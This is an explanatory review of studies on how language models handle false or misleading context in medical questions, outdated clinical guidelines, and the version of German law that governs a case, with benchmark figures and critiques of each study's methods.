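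It is usually sensible to doubt a patient's theory about a diagnosis, but not a patient's report of an allergy. Every patient claim in the single-sentence test supported a wrong answer, so we can't tell from the low flip rate whether models would also discount a claim that was true and important.

The content of the sentence also mattered, and the most harmful sentences resembled the rules clinicians use to make decisions. Invented exceptions, such as a false contraindication for the correct drug, flipped 64.1% of correct answers, and altered numerical thresholds flipped 60.9%. Irrelevant clinical details that merely pointed towards another diagnosis flipped 20.9%.

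### Why the best exam score did not bring the most resistance

Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning answered the most questions correctly, but adding one false sentence lowered its accuracy to 29.9%, compared with 53.0% for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because the flip rate counts only questions the model had already answered correctly. Gemini resisted most patients' claims and flipped on only 8.0% of questions when every option had a sentence in its favour, but official-sounding rules overturned 94.1% of its correct answers.

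More reasoning raised the flip rate of both Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.7% at low reasoning to 65.0% at high reasoning, while its accuracy on the original questions barely changed. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite became more accurate on the original questions, but its flip rate rose from 37.5% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by about three points each with more reasoning.

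Perhaps a model that reasons longer also applies a false rule more thoroughly. The exam format could also contribute. Candidates in a medical exam are supposed to accept the question's description of the patient, so a model trained on thousands of these questions might treat an added sentence as part of the question. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

### How much harm the wrong answers could do

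The harm from a wrong multiple-choice answer can range from trivial to fatal. Zhou and colleagues asked a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries to judge answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave after being shown a false sentence. In 34 of the panel's 89 reviews (38.2%), the model had relied on the false claim, answered wrongly and created a risk of serious harm. In another 41, the answer was wrong but the risk was low or moderate. The model rejected the claim and answered correctly in only 5.

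In most of the reviewed answers, the false sentence had already misled the model, so the 38.2% figure mainly describes how bad such answers are, not the share of all answers that are dangerous. The figure also depends on how disagreements are counted. Two reviewers judged 64 of the cases, and Zhou and colleagues used the more severe judgement when the reviewers disagreed. Counting a case only if both reviewers put it in the worst category lowers the share to 20.2%.

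The panel also checked whether the original answer was still the best one after the false sentence was added. It was in 75 of the 89 cases (84.3%). In the other 14, a model may have had a good reason to change its answer, for example because the added claim could be true in some hospitals. This weakens the headline result but doesn't overturn it. Even if the same proportion holds across the whole benchmark and models flipped on every doubtful question, the flip rate on the sound ones would still be about 42%. Serious harm was also more common in the cases where the reviewers thought the added claim was clearly false (29 of 65).

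### Trials of toasters and mustard gas

The false claims in MedMisBench had to be plausible, whereas *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested absurd evidence.

They began with questions from an existing collection based on Cochrane reviews, in which experts combine the results of several clinical trials. Each question asks whether some outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with the reports of the relevant trials. Mo and colleagues kept 203 questions to which the experts had a clear answer. They then replaced the name of the treatment throughout the question and the reports, and left the methods and results alone. The replacement was one of four kinds:

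- a nonsense word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, such as insulin, usually for a different condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illicit substance, such as mustard gas or heroin

The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 altered questions.

Mo and colleagues used two measures. The first, the evidence adherence rate, is the share of answers that match the experts' answer to the original question. Replacing the drug with a toaster leaves the results in the reports unchanged, so a model that treats the toaster exactly like the drug will reach the same conclusion as the experts. A high rate is therefore good on the original questions but worrying when a toaster has replaced the drug. Some matches are luck, because the experts' answer was "no difference" for nearly half of the questions. The second measure is the share of answers that are "uncertain",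 an option the models always had.

The nine models were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven open models, all of them now old. Without the trial reports, they were more often uncertain about the altered questions than about the originals, so they detected the oddity at least to some extent. With the reports, they followed the evidence about as closely for mustard gas as for the real treatment. Mo and colleagues looked for refusals in 1,600 answers and found none.

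They also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the written reasoning for signs that the model had detected the problem. Its judgements matched human ones in 90% of a sample of 70. With the trial reports present, models almost never stated outright that the treatment made no sense, and when the treatment was a toxic substance, up to 80% of answers showed no hesitation. One model planned to compare results from "the ladder arm" of a trial with those from the standard arm. Another suggested that a "SIM card" might be some flat, possibly absorbable material. There were exceptions, such as a model that described cocaine as addictive and toxic and questioned the article's findings.

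A case study of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, may help explain why the doubts fade. Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish everyday objects from treatments using the model's internal signals, then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in the altered reports. By about the sixth mention, the signals for "toaster" looked like those for a treatment. This didn't happen when the word was scattered through unrelated sentences from trial reports, so medical vocabulary alone wasn't enough to cause the change. The study tested only one word in one model, but it suggests that a consistent document can temporarily change what a word means to the model.

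### Why sceptical prompts help little

Mo and colleagues found that telling models to be suspicious of the evidence helped little. Their prompt told models to check whether each article offered valid and sufficient evidence, to question whether its claims were plausible, and to lean towards "uncertain" if they were not. With this prompt, swapping the real treatment for a false one still raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Asking the model to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference.

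They also tried two more elaborate methods on two small models. In one, a separate model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence beforehand. In the other, the model first answered from memory and was then given that answer alongside the reports. Both methods made the models slightly more uncertain and more likely to note the problem in their reasoning, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

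Part of the explanation may be that the reports describe properly conducted trials. A model that follows the instruction and inspects the methods and numbers will find little wrong, because the only fault is the name of the treatment. The multiple-choice prompt also defined "uncertain" in terms of imprecise evidence or missing data, which doesn't fit a trial with precise results for a toaster. That definition can't be the whole explanation, though, since models behaved similarly when they answered in their own words.

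A more specific warning worked better against plausible falsehoods. Zhou and colleagues told models that the added context might be false or outdated, and that they should ignore it if it conflicted with the patient's case or accepted medical knowledge. On a subset of 600 questions, the flip rate fell from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.5% to 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. These models could return to a correct answer in memory, whereas a model reading about a toaster can only express doubt. The warning also lowered Gemini's accuracy on the original questions by about four points.

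Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web reduced its flip rate much further, from 81.5% to 16.1%, but the questions were very hard and the model had initially answered only about 30 correctly. Flash-Lite's flip rate was still 40.7% with the same tools.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

Medical studies can contradict each other even when no experimenter has altered them. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) took the official patient leaflets for 1,476 medicines sold in Australia and turned their headings into questions, such as whether a medicine has any side effects. They then searched the PubMed database for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 and had five open models answer the questions from five abstracts at a time.

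Javadi and colleagues used three sets of abstracts. The first contained those that best matched the question, with some preference for recent ones. The second contained those that contradicted the other search results most, and the third contained those that contradicted them least. They used a classifier that compares pairs of sentences to identify contradictions. They then measured how many words each answer shared with the leaflet.

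In all five models, the overlap was lower for the most contradictory abstracts than for the best-matching ones. Javadi and colleagues report an average fall of 18.2%, but the scores in their table give about 12%. Most of that fall probably has little to do with contradiction, because the most contradictory abstracts were also less relevant to the question than the best-matching ones. The least contradictory abstracts were less relevant too, and the overlap for these two sets differed by only about 4%.

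Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical accuracy, because "take this with alcohol" and "do not take this with alcohol" share nearly all their words. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that natural contradictions make answers worse, and it doesn't show how often they make answers dangerous.

Weak research can lead to errors even when the guideline is clear. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.0% on recommendations from the American Heart Association. Of its 158 errors, 101 concerned recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion, and only 3 concerned those with the strongest trial evidence. Some of this gap may reflect how many recommendations there are of each kind.

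### The case for following the evidence

In HealthContradict, GPT-4o's error rate fell from 22.5% to 2.5% when it was given a correct page, so it would be a mistake to conclude that medical models should rely more on their memory.

The same results show how reliable a source must be before it is worth supplying. If a page is right with probability p, GPT-4o's expected score with one page is 97.5p + 64.5(1 − p). This exceeds its closed-book score of 77.5 when p is above about 0.39, so a page that is right only half the time would still help. GPT-4.1-mini is misled by wrong pages more often, and for it p has to be above about 0.71. For Llama-3.1-8B no value of p is high enough, since even right pages lowered its score. A hospital would want a higher threshold if the errors from wrong pages were more dangerous than other errors.

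A model must also follow the document to use a guideline that changed after the model's knowledge cutoff, or to answer questions about a new drug. A model that finished training last year can't tell the name of a drug approved this year from an invented one like "blirbex". If models rejected every unfamiliar treatment, retrieval would fail where people need it most. Models can't simply reject every toxic substance either, because doctors use some poisons as treatments, such as arsenic trioxide for a form of leukaemia.

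Mo and colleagues agree that faithfulness to the supplied context is generally desirable, and they don't prescribe how a model should respond to every false trial. They object that models treated a made-up drug, a bowling ball and mustard gas in nearly the same way, as if safety should never override faithfulness.

The two aims conflict less than the experiments suggest. A careful pharmacist asked about a trial of heroin for infants could say what the report found and add that nobody should act on it. A yes-or-no answer leaves no room for that warning. But even when Mo and colleagues let models write freely, the warnings were mostly missing, so the answer format doesn't fully explain their absence.

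### From planted falsehoods to clinics

In all three main experiments, the model always received false evidence, so the error rates apply only when the evidence is wrong. A false sentence with nothing to contradict it is also an unusually hard case. A search normally returns several documents, which is closer to the condition in which GPT-5.4 flipped on 4.2% of questions. Real evidence can also mislead without being false. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) takes 1,050 diagnostic cases and adds believable findings that point towards the wrong disease, while leaving the decisive finding in place. In one case, an ear test result that suggests fluid behind the eardrum appears before the finding that identifies the real cause.

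Studies of tools already in use have more mixed results. OpenEvidence is a service for clinicians that retrieves medical literature and answers with citations. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 questions and confirmed none as fabricated. The study didn't check whether the cited papers supported the answers, which seems to be where the problems occur. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found errors of interpretation despite accurate citations, and less consistent accuracy in complex cases. In September 2026, UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* reported that the service had given a dangerously high drug dose and misread research.

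Other evaluations are more favourable. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries ran searches on ten common conditions, and about 88% of the answers were rated completely or almost entirely accurate. However, the study's own authors did the rating, and published findings are least likely to conflict on common conditions.

The effect on the patient also depends on whether the clinician notices the error. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in which a language model advised clinicians in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Its guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet it gave harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters, most often about medication. Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of those encounters, or about one in 22 of all encounters. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

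## What happens when medical guidance changes after a model has learned it?

In 2024 the European Association of Urology advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder, but it removed the advice in 2025. A model trained on the earlier guideline may still retain that advice. Unlike the planted falsehoods in the previous section, the advice was sound by the standards of its time.

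### One reversal

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the drug accelerated approval for this cancer, which let the company sell it on early evidence, provided that a later trial confirmed the benefit. *Current Landscape and Evolving Role of Targeted Agents in Urothelial Carcinoma* (2026) reports that tumours responded in 27% of 113 patients in the early trial, which had no comparison group. The later trial randomly assigned 711 patients to the drug or to chemotherapy. *Overcoming resistance in advanced urothelial carcinoma* (2025) reports that more tumours responded to the drug (23% against 14%), but patients didn't live significantly longer, and more of those on the drug died with dangerously low white-cell counts. In October 2024 the manufacturer announced that it would withdraw the US approval for this cancer (Gilead, 2024). The European Association of Urology's *Muscle-invasive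 and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (2025) gives that withdrawal as the reason for removing the recommendations.

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate an error a model could make. A doctor asks about a patient whose cancer has progressed after chemotherapy and immunotherapy. The model recommends the drug and cites the 27% response rate, the FDA approval and the 2024 guideline. A doctor who checked these citations would find that they are all real, but the answer omits the later trial and the withdrawal. The patient could suffer severe side effects without a proven survival benefit and lose time that could have been spent on another treatment.

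Removing all knowledge of the drug from the model wouldn't solve the problem, because Gilead kept the drug's approvals for breast cancer. Retrieval may not solve it either, because deleting a recommendation leaves little text for a search to find. According to Huang and colleagues, the 2025 guideline still describes the drug's history but no longer recommends it. A search could return an old page that recommends the drug and a new page that only describes it.

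### What models remember

Several groups have tested whether models' medical knowledge is up to date by asking them questions without letting them look anything up. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) had GPT-4o-mini turn each Cochrane review published between 2000 and January 2024 into a question and a verdict: supported, refuted or not enough information. This produced a collection of 16,501 questions called MedRevQA. Cochrane reviewers often update their reviews as new trials appear. They had examined 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and had changed their verdict on 512 of them. In 2011, for example, they lacked the evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 the evidence supported a small benefit. The 512 questions form a second collection, MedChangeQA, whose verdicts two annotators checked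 by hand.

Eight models, including GPT-4o and two trained on medical papers, gave the old verdict on 32.0% to 40.6% of the changed questions. Choosing at random among the three verdicts would produce the old one a third of the time. Six of the eight matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, but only by 0.2 to 4.8 points in macro F1, and Llama 3.3 70B matched the new ones better by 7.4 points. The experiment shows that the models often failed to give the current verdict, but it is much weaker evidence that they had retained the old one.

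Averaged across five models, the score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any year before. The models' cutoffs were in 2023, so they can't explain a decline that began years earlier. Much of the decline probably occurred because newer reviews are repeated less often in the training data. Vladika and colleagues searched OLMo 2's public training data and found that the titles of older reviews generally appeared more often than those of newer ones. Smith and colleagues' formula for recall would predict the same pattern.

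Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, designed TempoMed-Bench, a test that separates outdated answers from other errors. They traced 3,411 clinical guidelines through their successive versions and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about what had changed. Each question offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

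| Share of answers (%) | Current | Outdated | Either wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 |

The rows don't add up to 100 because some answers were unusable. GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation five times as often as the two wrong answers combined, which suggests it had learned the old guidance. Part of the difference may exist because advice that experts once gave looks more plausible than advice that a language model made up for a test.

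GPT-4o looks much worse than GPT-5 in the first column, mainly because it abstained so often. When it chose a recommendation, it chose the current one 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.

Here too, accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines instead of dropping at the cutoff, so a clinic can't assume that a model knows a guideline just because it came out before then. The models were also poor at recalling earlier recommendations. When Guan and colleagues asked about the older version of a guideline by year, accuracy was 25% to 54% of what it was for the current version. Someone reviewing whether a doctor's decision in 2018 was reasonable at the time would need to know the older version.

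In a further test, the researchers presented an old and a new recommendation and asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each one was correct. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right year in 3.6% of cases, and its answers followed no coherent pattern in 78.2%. Judging by these percentages, the sample was probably only about 55 guideline changes. The standard was also strict, since a few stray answers among the 54 for each case could make it count as incoherent.

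### Accepting the new advice and rejecting the old

A model can endorse both current advice and advice that contradicts it. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 195 current recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote an incompatible version of each, for example by changing an age limit from 60 to 70. They used a language model to turn them into 4,290 clinical scenarios, called DriftMedQA, and asked seven models to endorse or reject the advice in each.

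GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80%. Wu and colleagues also calculated a conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = pairs with both versions endorsed / pairs with at least one version endorsed

Even the lowest ratio, Ministral-8B's, was 0.34, so in about a third of those pairs it approved two recommendations that can't both be right.

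Wu and colleagues call the altered versions "pseudo-outdated" because they may never have appeared in any guideline. A model that endorses one may just tend to agree with whatever it is given, so DriftMedQA is weak evidence about whether models have memorized outdated guidance. But GPT-4o approved most of the advice it was given, which shows that asking a model whether advice is correct is a bad way to check whether that advice is current.

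### When the new guidance is in the prompt

If models don't reliably remember current guidance, a system can look it up. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 two sets of biomedical search tools. GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines rose by 5.6 percentage points with one set and fell by 3.2 with the other, while GPT-4.1's changed by about one point either way. In one failure they describe, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved other web pages and then answered incorrectly.

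Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, removed the search step to test whether models can use a new guideline once they have it. They kept pairs from Guan and colleagues' guideline histories in which the later document directly revised the earlier one. GPT-5 listed the changes in each pair and then, in a separate pass, checked every change against both texts. The resulting dataset, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revisions from 308 guideline updates. The revisions include 541 new recommendations, 75 removals and 73 replacements. Most of the others change details such as a dose, a threshold, the group of eligible patients or the strength of the advice.

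There were three evidence conditions:

- **Closed-book:** the model received only the clinical topic and had to give the current recommendation.
- **Prior-only:** it also received the old recommendation and its year.
- **Full-evidence:** it received the old recommendation and a passage from the updated guideline, with both years, and had to update the recommendation.

Zeng and colleagues then scored the full-evidence answers in three ways. An answer *recognises* the revision if it reflects the main direction of the change. It is *clinically correct* if it is consistent with the current recommendation. It *fully incorporates* the revision if it includes every clinically important part, such as who should receive the treatment and at what dose.

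Suppose an old guideline recommends drug A for all adults, and the new one recommends drug B for adults with healthy kidneys. The answer "give adults drug B" only partly incorporates the revision because it omits the condition about kidney health, and it would be clinically wrong for a patient with kidney failure. An answer that left out a less important detail, such as a follow-up appointment, might be incomplete but still clinically correct.

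| Full-evidence condition (%) | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated | Gap between first and last (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 | 21.3 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 | 30.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
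| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 | 36.7 |

All 14 models recognised far more revisions than they fully incorporated. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, recognised nearly every revision but gave an incomplete update more than a fifth of the time. A test that only checked whether a model had noticed the new guideline would miss most of these failures. Larger models usually did better on all three scores, but within each family the gap between recognising revisions and fully incorporating them didn't shrink significantly with size. MedGemma's medical training didn't close it either.

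GPT-5 built the collection and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect both. But the gap doesn't seem to depend on the grader. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap was 31.4 points instead of 32.3. Two physicians also judged 300 answers, a sample deliberately weighted towards certain kinds of revision, such as replacements. They judged that 92.3% recognised the revision and 52.0% fully incorporated it. This was somewhat stricter than GPT-5, which put full incorporation at 57.3% on the same answers. Of the 144 answers the physicians judged incomplete, 61 were clinically wrong. The other 83 left something out but were consistent with current guidance, so the share of incomplete answers overstates how often the advice would be wrong.

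### What the gap measures

Qwen3-4B, the model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, didn't fully incorporate the revised guidance in 41.5% of its answers, but only 5.9% of its answers retained outdated content. The common errors were omitted details, lost qualifiers, partial updates, and advice with the wrong strength or for the wrong group of patients.

Outdated content was more likely to remain in the model's answers when a revision adjusted existing advice than when it added something new. It remained in 10.7% of answers about changes in the strength of a recommendation and 10.6% of those about widened eligibility, compared with 3.0% for additions. Replacements had the lowest rate of full incorporation, at 41.1%, although the model recognised 94.5% of them. Overall, the differences in full incorporation between kinds of revision weren't statistically significant.

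Even the 5.9% may not come from memory, because the model could have copied the old recommendation from the prompt. Testing this would require a condition that includes the new passage but not the old recommendation, and none of the three conditions does. ChronoEvo therefore measures how well a model revises advice when it has both versions in front of it, rather than how well it overrides a memory.

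The set-up may also have made omissions more likely. Models were prompted for a direct and concise recommendation but scored on whether they included every important component. They had more trouble fully incorporating longer new recommendations, as one would expect if they were dropping details to keep their answers short. Zeng and colleagues also describe checking the reference answers against the full guidelines, whereas the models saw only a supporting passage, which may sometimes have lacked a detail needed for the score. A missing kidney warning could still cause harm, but prompting models for every condition and exception might reduce such omissions.

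Zeng and colleagues tried a different prompt on Qwen3-4B, with the same information but a firmer instruction to put the updated evidence ahead of conflicting older advice. Answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and answers that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could easily be chance. This makes sense if most of the shortfall is omissions, because telling a model which source to trust doesn't tell it to include everything in that source.

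### Retraining on old and new guidance

A developer can instead update the model's memory. Huang and colleagues did this for cancer care with Qwen3-4B. They showed the model current recommendations from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US guideline body, and asked whether each was correct. When the model rejected one, they recorded the alternative it preferred and its explanation of the difference. They used these contrasts to write 2,530 training items in each of four formats. The most successful format was extended matching questions, in which several patient cases share one list of possible answers and the model has to match each patient to the right recommendation.

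Cancer staging rules change. Since January 2025, for example, some lung cancers that used to be stage IIIA have been stage IIIB, which can mean radiotherapy and chemotherapy instead of surgery. The model was tested on SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 cases in which it had to work out a cancer's stage, or one component of it, from a patient's description. A separate benchmark, HealthBench Professional, measured whether the model could still handle ordinary questions from clinicians.

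| Qwen3-4B | Correct staging answer (%) | Correct answer and reasoning (%) | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 57.6 | 50.7 | 0.247 |
| Retrained, matching questions | 64.8 | 59.6 | 0.263 |
| Retrained, short-answer questions | 62.7 | 52.1 | 0.253 |
| Basic retrieval, no retraining | 59.6 | 47.2 | 0.177 |
| Knowledge editing (RECIPE) | 63.8 | 49.2 | 0.099 |

Knowledge editing aims to change specific facts without broader retraining. RECIPE, one such method, improved the model's staging answers nearly as much as retraining with matching questions did, but it made the model's answers to clinicians much worse. Retraining avoided that damage but still left more than a third of the staging answers wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.3% without any of this training.

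It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from replacing old knowledge. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on cases whose staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions. It rose by 6.3 points on cases with fewer changes, so most of the gain may reflect better staging in general. Using an earlier rule would change the answer in only 2.5% of the cases.

An outdated benchmark can make such progress look like a decline. Huang and colleagues also used MedGUIDE, a benchmark with an answer key from 2024 guidelines. By the time of their study, 92.2% of its liver-cancer answers still agreed with the latest guideline, but only 43.8% of its lung-cancer answers did. Retraining with matching questions raised the model's MedGUIDE score on liver cancer from 63.1% to 82.1% and lowered its score on lung cancer from 32.7% to 23.2%. Yet the same model improved from 44.8% to 58.4% on the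 lung cases in SEER-Bench, which follow current rules.

Retraining and retrieval can also work together. In DriftMedQA, giving Llama-3-8B the current recommendations through retrieval raised its conflict ratio from 0.45 to 0.70, perhaps because the model treated passages that closely resembled the altered advice as support for it. Wu and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the current version of each recommendation over the altered one. Training alone lowered the ratio to 0.43, and adding retrieval lowered it to 0.26. The conditions were favourable, because the training covered the same 195 recommendations as the test and the database contained nothing outdated.

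An update must also preserve advice that has not changed. One revision of the liver-cancer guideline changed the definition of high-risk patients, but a patient with a clear scan and a normal blood test should still return in six months. A model that has learned to revise old advice might change that interval for no reason. Developers would have to make these selective updates often, because the lung-cancer guideline goes through four to six versions a year.

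## Do models apply the version of the law that governs the case?

Lawyers often need an older version of a law, whereas doctors nearly always want the latest guideline. Courts usually judge what people did by the rules that applied when they did it, so a genuine, current amendment may have no bearing on the case. Here, "the law in force" means the version of a provision that applies to the date of the facts or of the decision.

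A model can therefore apply a rule from its training data that the legislature has since replaced, or make the opposite mistake and apply the current rule to events that happened under the old one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models for both mistakes with questions about German statutes.

### An email and a blood sample

In one question, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant can't find another flat and objects by email on 20 February. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it isn't a letter signed by hand. Until the end of 2024 the landlord would have been right, because the German Civil Code required such an objection in writing. Since 1 January 2025 the Code has required only "text form", which means a legible message that names its sender. The email is therefore enough, and a model that applies the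 old rule will give the wrong answer.

Another question is set on 3 March 2017. A police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and slurs his speech, and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty. Today's Code of Criminal Procedure lets the police order the sample themselves in a drink-driving case, but that rule took effect on 24 August 2017. In March the officer needed a judge's order unless the delay would have endangered the evidence, so the officer's order was unlawful. A model that looks up the current text and applies it correctly will get this question wrong.

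Always applying the newest text would settle the first case correctly but not the second. Always applying the text in force when the facts occurred would settle both correctly, but that rule has exceptions. Many countries give a defendant the benefit of a milder criminal law passed after the offence, and new rules of procedure often apply at once to cases already under way. Legislatures also write transitional provisions that keep an old rule in force for only some people.

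### How the German test worked

Prior and colleagues took dated versions of six German statutes, including the civil, criminal-procedure and tax codes. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, looked for amendments that changed someone's rights, deadlines or amounts, and wrote cases whose answers depended on those changes. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked all 697 questions and kept 312. They removed, among others, questions whose answer was the same under both versions.

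Of the 312, 115, including the tenant's email, need an amendment from after November 2024, when the tested models' training data ended. Another 113, including the blood sample, need an older version of a single provision. The last 84 need several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one of these, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and causes a company to lose €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap for a company like this one is now €1.5 million, so under current law the company could recover its whole loss.

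Each model answered in four settings: closed-book, with web search, and with two retrieval systems that admit only provisions valid on the date in the question. Another model graded every answer from 0 to 1 on four criteria:

- whether the legal conclusion is right
- whether the reasoning that leads to it is right
- whether the answer relies on the right provisions
- whether it applies the right version of them

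A legal expert independently graded 192 of the answers, and the two sets of grades correlated at 0.85. The table shows the share of answers with a perfect grade on the first and last criteria. The retrieval columns show results for the system that searches by embeddings, and the older-law rows cover the single-provision questions.

| Perfect grades (%) | Outcome, closed-book | Outcome, web | Outcome, date-filtered | Version, closed-book | Version, web | Version, date-filtered |
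|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, law newer than its training | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law newer than its training | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 | 5.2 | 55.7 | 70.4 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older law | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 34.5 | 45.1 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older law | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 47.8 |

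Web search helped the two Claude models a great deal and the others much less. DeepSeek had no search tool, so a script ran one search and pasted in the snippets. The other models could search or answer without searching. ChatGPT-5.1 may have gained so little partly because it didn't search when it failed to recognize that its knowledge was out of date.

### Why outcome scores flatter the model

ChatGPT-5.1, tested closed-book, reached the right outcome on 46 of the 115 questions about new law, but it got a perfect grade for the version of the law on only 16 and for its reasoning on none. Many of these questions ask whether something was lawful or valid, so guessing would get about half of those right.

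The reviewers kept only questions whose answer depends on the version of the law, so a model that applied the old rule flawlessly would do far worse than a coin toss. ChatGPT-5.1's 40% is too high to fit that pattern, so many of its correct outcomes must have come from faulty reasoning. In the tenant's case, for example, a model could cite the old requirement of writing, wrongly treat an email as satisfying it, and still reach the correct conclusion that the objection is valid. The tenant would be no worse off, but a lawyer who copied the argument into a letter would be citing a rule that no longer exists.

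The zero for reasoning, by contrast, understates ChatGPT-5.1's performance because it counts only perfect grades. The model's average grades for reasoning and version were around 0.2, so its answers had some merit.

Refusals also lower the scores. The closed-book prompt told models to rely only on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and to reply with a set sentence if the information was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave that reply to 22 of the 115 questions, and each refusal counted as a failure. A refusal is arguably the best answer to a question about law that the model has never seen. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, and Prior and colleagues report that in most cases the models confidently applied the superseded rule.

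### How the date filter works

In the blood-sample case, the retrieval system first picks out "March 3, 2017" with a simple text pattern. The model then names the relevant statute, here the Code of Criminal Procedure. Software discards any version of a provision that wasn't valid on that day, including the August 2017 text. It ranks the remaining passages by how closely their embeddings match the question's and gives the model the full provisions containing the top six. The second system replaces the ranking with the statute's table of contents, from which the model picks the provisions to read.

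The two systems performed about equally well on new law, which suggests that the date filter mattered more than the search method. Prior and colleagues also removed only the filter on a subset of questions, and accuracy fell substantially, though they don't report by how much.

Ordinary retrieval can't by itself pick out the version of a provision that governs the case, because the old and new versions usually share most of their words and so have nearly the same embeddings. A filter selects the governing version before any text reaches the model, so the model isn't given conflicting versions.

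The test suited the filter well because every question stated a date and the answer always lay in one of six statutes. A real client may mention the dates of a contract, an accident and an insurer's letter, and deciding which one counts is itself a legal question. The filter would also need to account for transitional provisions, which often sit in a different statute. If the filter uses the wrong date, it removes the correct text, and the model has no indication that the text existed.

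Some errors also remained after filtering. ChatGPT-5.2 declined to answer 20 of the 84 multi-provision questions with the embedding system, perhaps because the search missed a provision it needed. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on 73.8% of the same 84 questions with that system and 78.6% with the table of contents.

### Is there a recency bias?

Recency bias is a tendency to favour newer law when an older version governs. To look for it, Prior and colleagues divided the older-law questions at October 2014, the midpoint of their dates, and compared the outcome grades of the two halves. Overall, models did slightly better on the later half, by 0.04 to 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. The gap was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 0.20 to 0.24.

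For this reason they call their evidence mixed. If models had a built-in preference for recent law, that preference should also have appeared in closed-book answers. A simpler explanation that fits the pattern is that web pages about a statute mostly describe its current or recent wording, so a search for the law of 2008 often returns later wording. Questions about older law might also be harder. A more direct test would count how many of the wrong answers relied on the current version.

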